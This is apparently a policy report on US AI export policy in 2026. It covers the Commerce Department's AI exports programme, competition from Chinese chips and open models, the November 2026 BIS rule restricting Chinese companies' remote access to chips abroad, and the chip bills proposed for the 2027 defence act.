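Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that it had selected 33, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家 based on the agency's notice. Officials had meant to decide within about 11 weeks of receiving each proposal, so the last decisions came roughly two months late.

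Nineteen companies lead the 33 packages, and several lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* lists Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the 19. All four are large and have established foreign sales.

Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another consortium. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), its package includes its own cloud system, data tools from its subsidiary Informatica, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A customer could use this package without importing any chips, because Commerce counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer. "Exporting the stack" can therefore mean building a data centre abroad or selling a subscription. A subscription carries little risk of chip diversion,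 but it appeals less to a government that wants to keep its data and computing within its own borders.

Selection puts a package on a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers. It does not come with a contract, so the companies still have to find customers. By early December, 16 months after Trump's order, the programme had led to no publicly known exports. The first packages were chosen only in November, however, so the lack of a sale is weak evidence about demand.

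Meanwhile, American companies were making deals without the programme. On 2 November OpenAI, G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, announced a multi-year partnership. ADNOC will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to bring together oil-field planning, logistics and trading decisions that separate teams now handle with separate software, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). The deal puts an American model into the operations of a major state company, which is what the programme is meant to do elsewhere.

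### Whether the programme adds anything

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". If Microsoft would have won a customer without help, the government has spent money and diplomatic effort without increasing American influence.

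The list of selected companies partly supports this criticism. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Licensing priority also helps less than it sounds, because exporters need no licence to send AI chips to most countries. Where they do need one, prioritising some applicants makes others wait longer unless BIS hires more staff.

Officials could reply that the programme is for deals that private companies would otherwise lose. A government choosing a supplier for its tax office or hospitals may care about a loan, an ambassador's assurance or having one company responsible for the whole system. Chinese companies can often offer state-backed finance, which an American software company bidding alone cannot match. U.S. Department of Commerce officials say the programme will spread trusted American systems and deepen ties with allies. Howard Lutnick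 and William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, both present exports as necessary for American leadership in AI.

The application rules partly reflect this reasoning. Commerce favors proposals for markets where American support could change a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, and applicants must identify their foreign competitors. But applicants do not need to name a buyer, so officials approved packages before they could know whether any particular sale needed help. The on-demand route suits this purpose better because Commerce can ask whether a Chinese bidder is competing for each deal and what the American bidder lacks.

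*America's AI Exports Program*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends setting benchmarks for success. A count of packages or even of sales would be a poor benchmark, because it would include the deals that worry Winter-Levy and Tawil. A more informative benchmark would count the contracts for which a Chinese supplier had made a serious offer or private lenders had refused finance. IFP would also let American companies with no foreign partners take part without forming a consortium. A company with a good product for one layer of the stack should not have to assemble the other four to get an introduction to a foreign buyer, such as a health ministry.

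### What Chinese companies offer the same buyers

China appears to be a weak competitor in chips and a much stronger one in models. The administration expected most or all of Huawei's limited 2025 output to stay in China, and the few known attempts to sell abroad were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had not sold any there. Two months later Huawei was reportedly offering a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale.

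Huawei may well have exported more since then, but the difference in scale is large. If Qatar's 300,000 chips were all B200s, each with a total processing performance of 36,000, their total would be 10.8 billion. That is more than three times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei could have made in 2025, and it would go to a country of about 3 million people. A Gulf government that Washington turned away in 2025 or 2026 could not have bought anything comparable from China.

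Chinese open-weight models need no factories and are not in short supply. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Downloads overstate serious use, because a developer may try a model once and delete it, or download it many times automatically. The download figures also leave out closed American models, which people use over the internet. But they show that developers abroad already want Chinese models, which are available at a price that a package of paid American services cannot match.

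Selling American chips to a country does not ensure that it will also use American models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that runs on chips from the American company Cerebras but is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates had promised to work closely with Washington and were buying American hardware, but their researchers chose a Chinese base model because it was good and free to modify.

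The exports programme bars Chinese models from its packages, but it cannot stop a customer from installing one later on the same servers. To compete with Chinese models, the packages could include strong American open-weight models, which the programme's rules allow. This would help keep developers on American tools, though the company that made the model would earn less than it would from subscriptions to a closed one.

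### How market share is supposed to become influence

Supporters of the market-share strategy expect foreign sales to give the United States influence in four ways: customers find it hard to switch suppliers, their countries adopt American standards, the revenue keeps American companies ahead, and Washington can threaten to cut off supply. How each works depends on the layer of the stack.

**Switching costs** are highest where a customer has built its own work on top of the product. Developers who use CUDA have done this, and ADNOC will have done so once its planning and trading run through OpenAI's platform. Models are easier to replace. Many applications send text to a model and receive text back, so a developer can often change suppliers by altering a few settings and testing the results. Chips wear out or become outdated after several years, so customers can regularly reconsider their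 supplier. Sales of applications may therefore tie customers to the United States more firmly than sales of chips, although chips attract most of the political attention.

Standards are so far a weaker source of American influence. The executive order aims to spread American "governance models", but under the programme a package's security measures need only follow American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones that suit the market. A European buyer could apply European standards throughout. IFP suggests that packages include tools, developed with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that let foreign governments test AI systems themselves. If many governments tested models by American methods, developers everywhere would have reason to design for those tests. That would give the United States lasting influence even over countries that bought Chinese models, but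 it would take years and a good deal of trust.

Revenue from third countries is modest compared with American demand. If Qatar's purchases came to $20 billion, the low end of "tens of billions", and were spread evenly over two years, they would average $2.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $109 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so Qatar's purchases would add around 2% even if all the money went to Nvidia. The net gain is smaller still while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell many of the same chips to other buyers. Foreign revenue would matter more if American demand fell or if production grew enough to satisfy it.

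**The ability to withdraw supply** would give Washington the most direct power. It can switch off some products at once and others only slowly:

| Product | What Washington could stop | How soon the customer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model used over the internet | access to the model | immediately |
| Computing rented from an American company | access to the chips | immediately |
| Chips owned by a foreign company | new chips, spare parts and support | over months or years |
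| Open-weight model already downloaded | later versions | perhaps never |

Washington's leverage in Qatar depends heavily on who operates the chips. It could order American companies to suspend customers of the 200,000 chips they would run there, but QAI's 100,000 would keep working for years after a dispute unless BIS had required a technical means of disabling them. The last row applies to China as well. A ministry that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing does, so the spread of Chinese open models brings China users and goodwill but little power to coerce those users.

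Each threat to cut off supply also gives foreign buyers more reason to look for other suppliers. Foreign governments have seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again, and some will pay extra for systems that Washington cannot switch off. IFP recommends addressing these "sovereignty" concerns with data centres inside the buyer's country and with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that the operator cannot read it. These measures would make American systems easier to sell, but Washington would find it harder to shut down data centres that the buyer owned, and operators who could not see what customers were doing would find it harder to detect misuse. The administration cannot fully reassure buyers that it will not cut them off and also keep the threat credible.

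Evidence from the Gulf suggests that the United States has the most influence before it delivers the chips. G42 began removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024, when Washington was restricting chip exports to the Emirates and G42 wanted access to American technology. Qatar joined Pax Silica, a US-led group to secure technology supply chains, in January 2026, ten months before Commerce agreed to its 300,000 chips. It signed a memorandum on critical minerals alongside the chip deal, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. Qatar had other reasons to work with Washington, such as its reliance on American military protection, so the chips may not have been decisive. But in both countries American officials were using the tool of technology denial, the power to refuse a sale, and they could do so because the buyers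 had no comparable supplier.

Once the chips arrive, that influence lasts only as long as the buyer needs more of them. The Gulf states will probably need more for years, because each generation of chips makes the last one less competitive. They are also gaining influence of their own. Gulf state funds help pay for AI infrastructure in the United States. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, wants the Emirates to sell AI services to other countries from the Abu Dhabi campus. If he succeeds, customers in Africa and South Asia will depend on an Emirati company for services that run on American chips. Washington could still limit G42's supply, but doing so would also disrupt those customers and the American companies that share the site.

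## The November 2026 rule on offshore computing

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but those companies could still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, about the computing power of 750 H100s.

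The rule also adds licence requirements for countries where BIS fears diversion, and it restricts which companies may have advanced chips made. It is the Trump administration's broadest measure of technology denial so far. But BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so the rule's effect depends largely on decisions officials have not yet made.

### Renting and smuggling

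Renting is usually easier than smuggling for a Chinese company that cannot legally buy a chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to get around the controls. A company that rents does not risk losing a shipment to customs, and it can transfer the finished model to China as a file.

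The practice is several years old. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US sanctions, rented access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100, through third parties. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether that included renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest.

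The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight H100s, the company had access to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold.

The total amount of rented computing is hard to establish. BIS did not quantify it when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Import figures are a poor substitute because Malaysia's imports include chips that American cloud companies use to serve customers across Asia.

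In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were H100s, the median would come to about 2.2 billion TPP, or some 70% of the most that Huawei could have made in 2025. The low end would come to 5%.

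Court cases prove that smuggling happens but show only a small part of it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. A year later, Jensen Huang admitted under oath that some American AI chips had reached China through diversion, but he didn't say how many.

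### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that split from a Chinese games business in 2023 and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion.

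The allegations grew in November 2026. Huang had briefly resigned from Nvidia, partly because of his relationship with a Chinese business associate who was a Megaspeed executive. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that she had helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a report that the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

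All of this is still allegation. Neither article reports a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips or that its executive worked for the Chinese government.

The outcome of the investigation could depend on where the chips are. If Megaspeed sent them to China without a licence, it broke rules that had existed for years. But BIS's published advice on cloud services had appeared to allow keeping them in South-East Asia and renting them to Chinese companies.

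### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts renting by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten's briefing *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries under embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

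The number of chips that reaches the threshold depends on the model:

H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They could repeat the run behind DeepSeek's R1 in about four months. The threshold therefore rules out training a leading model on rented chips without a licence, but it still allows training useful smaller models.

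BIS counts "linked data centers" together, even if the link is purely digital, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains the term as sites networked to work as a single pool.

Law firms describe the count slightly differently. National Law Review (2026) writes of access for "a company" from a restricted country, while Holland & Knight write of "companies". The difference would matter to an operator with ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s, because together they use about 16 million TPP, but each uses far less than 12 million.

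A second uncertainty is how the rule treats customers who use several operators. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them reaching the threshold. It could not easily train one large model on those chips, and if it linked the sites itself, they might count as one pool. For inference, however, 7,000 scattered H100s work almost as well as they would in one place. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how BIS adds up sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

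### Checking the customer's customer

The rule also covers indirect access, because a Chinese company could use the chips through a customer from another country. It applies, for example, if a Singaporean firm rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Operators therefore have to know something about their customers' business as well as their ownership.

Exporters must check this before they ship and obtain records of how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. This gives Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to avoid secretive buyers.

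The obligation continues after delivery. If an operator later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it bought the chips second-hand. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this. The restriction also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

These checks rely mainly on documents, which smugglers can forge. They would work better alongside evidence of where the chips are, which the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to provide. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. An operator that imported 10,000 H100s but used only enough electricity for 1,000 would have to explain where the rest went.

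### Existing contracts and recommender systems

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing to companies from restricted countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though the 12 million TPP threshold is the natural reading.

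The threat of future restrictions may work well against an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips to stay in business, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it expects to need.

The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products, posts or videos according to users' behaviour. ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, could benefit greatly. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The supplier must file a report with BIS that lists the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made.

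The exemption is reasonable in principle, since a better video feed does little for China's army. It will be hard to police, because the GPUs that rank videos during the day can train a language model at night, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference. Katten also note that BIS contradicts the exemption in the preamble, where it gives operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

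### The dispute over earlier contracts

BIS claims in the preamble that some of this renting had been illegal since 2023. It considers a data centre's chips to have been "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was the sole or main remote user (with more than half of the computing). BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

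The claim surprised lawyers because it contradicted the long-standing advice of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on cloud services. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply chips to Chinese companies abroad, but said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop their existing work (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering, in its new reading of the rules, a prohibition that had supposedly been there all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

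An operator could reasonably say it relied on the earlier advice. BIS has a better argument when a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them through an intermediary and used nearly all of them. That arrangement differs from an ordinary cloud service, where many customers share chips the operator bought for itself.

BIS's power to make the rule is also open to challenge. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. WilmerHale note that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The government can argue that the rule controls chips and their transfer, which existing law covers. This argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for a data centre that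 merely takes on a new customer.

### New licence requirements by country

Smuggled chips usually pass through a third country, so the rule requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how much its government helps with enforcement.

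Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence in the five countries if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, chip models, quantities and final destination. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Although the rule is a technology-denial measure, this exception promotes US market share by steering South-East Asian customers towards American cloud companies.

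The Emirates receive better treatment. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved them into a group of favoured countries, most of which can import AI chips without a licence. Chip exports to the Emirates still need one, unless they involve only companies BIS has approved in advance.

| Transaction | Main exception | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries | Recommender systems | Case by case |
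| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | American companies, with monthly reports | Case by case |
| Chips for the Emirates | Transactions between preapproved companies | Presumption of approval |
| Chips for other countries under the restored 2023 requirement, such as Saudi Arabia | None specific to the country | Presumption of approval |
| Chips for China or Chinese companies | Case-by-case review for the H200 and other chips below the January ceilings, if sent to China | Presumption of denial |

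A Singaporean company thus faces a less favourable standard than a Saudi one, although Singapore is a close security partner of the United States. This is partly because Singapore is a trading hub, and chips bound for other countries can pass through it, either physically or only on paper. The Gulf states have also negotiated their own security terms with Washington, and Singapore may now try to do the same.

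BIS also warns governments that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licences for its chips or lower its status in the export control system.

### Who may have advanced chips made

Instead of buying or renting American chips, a Chinese company could design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor.

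BIS responded in January 2025 by telling manufacturers to presume that chips from their most advanced processes were data-centre AI chips, which need a licence, unless they could show otherwise. The new rule removes two ways of showing otherwise when the designer or its parent company is based in China, another country on BIS's control lists or one of the five new countries. The designer generally needs to be "approved" or "authorized" by BIS. A factory that makes AI chips for any other designer now needs a licence, wherever it sends them.

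This part of the rule also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, because that status is open only to companies from certain allied countries and Taiwan. Israeli designers without individual approval from BIS therefore face immediate disruption. BIS could have guarded against Chinese companies using Israeli firms as fronts by checking who owns those firms.

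### Compared with the Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled how much computing power each country could have. The new rule mostly controls who uses it.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total limit for a country such as Malaysia | 790 million TPP over three years by default | None |
| Order of 1,000 H100s by a local company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence |
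| Same order by a local company in Poland or India | No licence | No licence, unless Chinese customers will use more than 12 million TPP |
| Large data centre in Poland or India | Counts against the cap, or the company needs validated status | Same as a small order |
| Weights of advanced closed models | Licence for most countries | No control |

The new approach is fairer to countries such as Poland, whose companies can buy as many chips as they like if they do not rent many of them to China. It also matches the security concern more closely, since a chip in Warsaw that serves Polish hospitals does not help China's army. But country caps were easier to enforce, because BIS could count the chips it had licensed for a country. It now needs to know who uses a data centre's computers, which can change daily.

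Case-by-case review gives officials more discretion than either a cap or a presumption. They could approve a Chinese company's rental of 2,000 H100s for medical research and refuse the same number to a company that works with the army. They could also approve nearly everything, or nothing, without changing the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS will make these decisions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If BIS had doubts about the rule, it could weaken it considerably through the licences it grants.

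### Costs and China's response

Data-centre operators in South-East Asia are likely to lose the most, because many of them built for Chinese demand. Nvidia's loss depends on whether it can sell the same chips elsewhere. The reported $12 billion of Megaspeed deals equals about a ninth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026. Other buyers would probably take those chips while demand exceeds supply, but Nvidia's loss would be more serious if supply caught up.

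The Chinese government said the rule was contrary to the consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November despite the objection, and Holland & Knight described it as in force on 1 December.

Chinese companies can apply for licences, rent below the threshold, or move their work to chips in China. American policy is inconsistent on the last option, because BIS had licensed ByteDance to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips for use in China. If those chips were H200s, that is about a hundred times as many as ByteDance may now rent from one foreign data centre without a licence. Beijing had been holding back H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, but may now have to choose between allowing more imports and leaving its AI companies short of computing power.

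Supporters of the market-share strategy have a good argument for letting Chinese companies rent more chips abroad. A company that rents chips in Malaysia still writes software for Nvidia's hardware, and Washington can press the operator to cut off the company's access at any time, which it cannot do with an H200 in Hangzhou. Officials who favour denial would answer that the customer keeps any model it trained before the cut-off. That answer is strong for a company that trains one important model and copies it home, but weaker for one that rents chips to run a service, because its service stops when it loses access.

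### The reasons BIS gave

In the rule's summary and opening background, the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing the danger that advanced AI could support foreign armies and intelligence services. It mentions weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These sections contain no forecast of how fast AI will improve.

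The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement comes closer to an argument about pace. It refers to "rapid advancement" in cloud computing and AI infrastructure, which has made it easier to use American chips remotely. That is a reason to close the gap soon, regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

The threshold is fixed at 12 million TPP, unlike the Diffusion Rule's rising allowances for approved companies. As the leading clusters grow, that amount will become a smaller share of the computing needed to compete at the frontier. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If they halve the amount they need, 758 H100s could do in two months what now takes four, and BIS would have to lower the threshold to restrict the same models.

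## The chip bills in the 2027 defence act

BIS can weaken its November rule by granting licences freely, or rewrite it if the administration changes its policy. Three bills in Congress would limit that freedom by writing parts of export policy into law. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China and would ban sales of the most powerful chips. The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

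Supporters want to attach all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US military policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so attaching bills to it can help them pass when they might fail alone. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to clear the plan, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. None of the bills had become law yet. Negotiators had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass the defence act, and Trump had to sign it.

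### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast introduced the bill on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the full text that Mast offered in June. Later negotiations changed the three bills very little, according to Eastland's sources.

The June text creates two tiers of data-centre chips. A company from China or another "country of concern" could buy a *covered* chip only after a review by Congress. BIS would have to refuse every application for a *restricted* chip, which generally means one with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more. The limit is much lower for new products, so that Nvidia cannot design a strong chip just below 21,000.

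| Chip | What would happen to a Chinese company's order |
|---|---|
| H20 | Review by Congress, because of the chip's fast memory |
| H200 | Review by Congress |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Refusal |
| Any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800 | Refusal |

A new chip with the H20's specifications would still need only a review, so Nvidia could keep designing inference chips for China. The bill also excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's marketing may therefore determine whether the bill would affect the millions of RTX Pro cards that Chinese companies have ordered.

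Before approving the export of a covered chip, BIS would send two congressional committees the proposed licence, with the buyer's name and the quantity, and wait 30 days, or 60 in late summer. During that time, Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Congress has reviewed arms sales in this way since 1976.

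Congress's power to block a sale is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Congress did not override any of the vetoes.

The certification requirement might restrain BIS more. BIS would have to certify that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly, and that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Officials would struggle to certify this honestly for Tencent or Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

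The June text would also cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers and bar BIS from issuing new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text sets no deadline for this document, so the administration could end the freeze quickly or let it continue. The document would have to assess whether China would slow its own chipmaking if its companies could buy American chips, as supporters of the market-share strategy have long assumed.

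The bill would make exporting easier for some American companies. A "trusted" company could install its own chips in most countries without a licence if it kept at least half its computing power in the United States, screened its customers and passed annual checks. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The Diffusion Rule had a similar requirement to keep half of computing power in the United States, but it also limited how much a company could put in each other country. Under the bill, Microsoft could benefit in Saudi Arabia, while Humain, the Saudi state company, would still need licences.

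### The Chip Security Act

The second bill deals with smuggling. The House China Select Committee published a 2025 draft that gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) then listed acceptable methods, including visits to count the chips, certificates from American operators, and "ping-based" checks.

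In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there to a Singapore server would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key and answer from a machine near the server.

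The check shows only where a chip is, so a server in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented all of it. According to the House Rules Committee (2026), the June 2026 version starts with a study of ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, which is a broader task than locating it. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

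Nvidia and other chip companies objected through their industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia has since weakened that objection by saying, on 30 November, that it would make foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, excluding what companies would spend.

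### The Match Act

The Match Act is about the machines that make chips. Since 2019 the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling China its best machines, which print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light. Chinese factories instead use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and the Match Act would block the sale of most DUV machines that China can still buy. It would also cover other equipment, such as advanced etching tools.

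Under the April text, American agencies would have 150 days to certify to Congress that allied suppliers had adopted matching controls. If they could not, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself, through a rule that extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists five Chinese companies whose factories would all be off limits: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that covering whole companies is meant to stop them from buying tools for an old factory and moving them to an advanced one.

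Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a commentary from early December, puts the deadline for allies at eight months instead of 150 days, so negotiators may have lengthened it. It cites an estimate that Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. These machines would keep running after a sales ban, although industry insiders think that only about 40% of the AI chips they make on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%.

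A ban on servicing would have affected them sooner, because such machines need regular maintenance. The April version of the bill included one, but the latest version would let toolmakers ask for American permission to continue. That change weakened the part of the bill most likely to reduce Chinese chip production within a year or two. However, the Hindustan Times commentary warns that if ASML left China, a Chinese lithography company could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

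The commentary's other objections are about the ban's economic effects. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, and that money helps pay for research. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a wider ban would give them more customers. But that growth happened while China could still buy most DUV machines, so continued sales would probably not stop it.

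### The objection to writing controls into law

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman opposes all three bills, arguing that US companies would lose market share. He had voted for a provision in the defence act of 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He expects buyers of AI systems to turn to non-American suppliers too, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

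The Huawei figures are hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Kessler's estimate of at most 200,000 chips for all of 2025. Huawei may have shipped chips from stock, or the two counts may include different products. Either way, its sales are growing fast, and Beijing's restrictions on imports, not just American controls, helped cause that growth.

The satellite case better supports the narrower point that Congress corrects mistakes slowly. Congress did not let the president relax the satellite rules until the defence act for 2013, whereas the administration reversed its H20 ban in three months.

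### From the Gain AI Act to the 2027 defence act

Congress had tried to restrict chip sales a year earlier. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before any went to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Negotiators dropped it from the final act that December after the White House and Nvidia opposed it. The administration then adopted part of the idea in the January H200 rule, which included protections for American buyers.

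Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed the SAFE Chips Act in early December 2025. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have had to deny China any chip more advanced than those China could already buy. After that, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, the department would have had to give Congress a month's notice before changing the rules.

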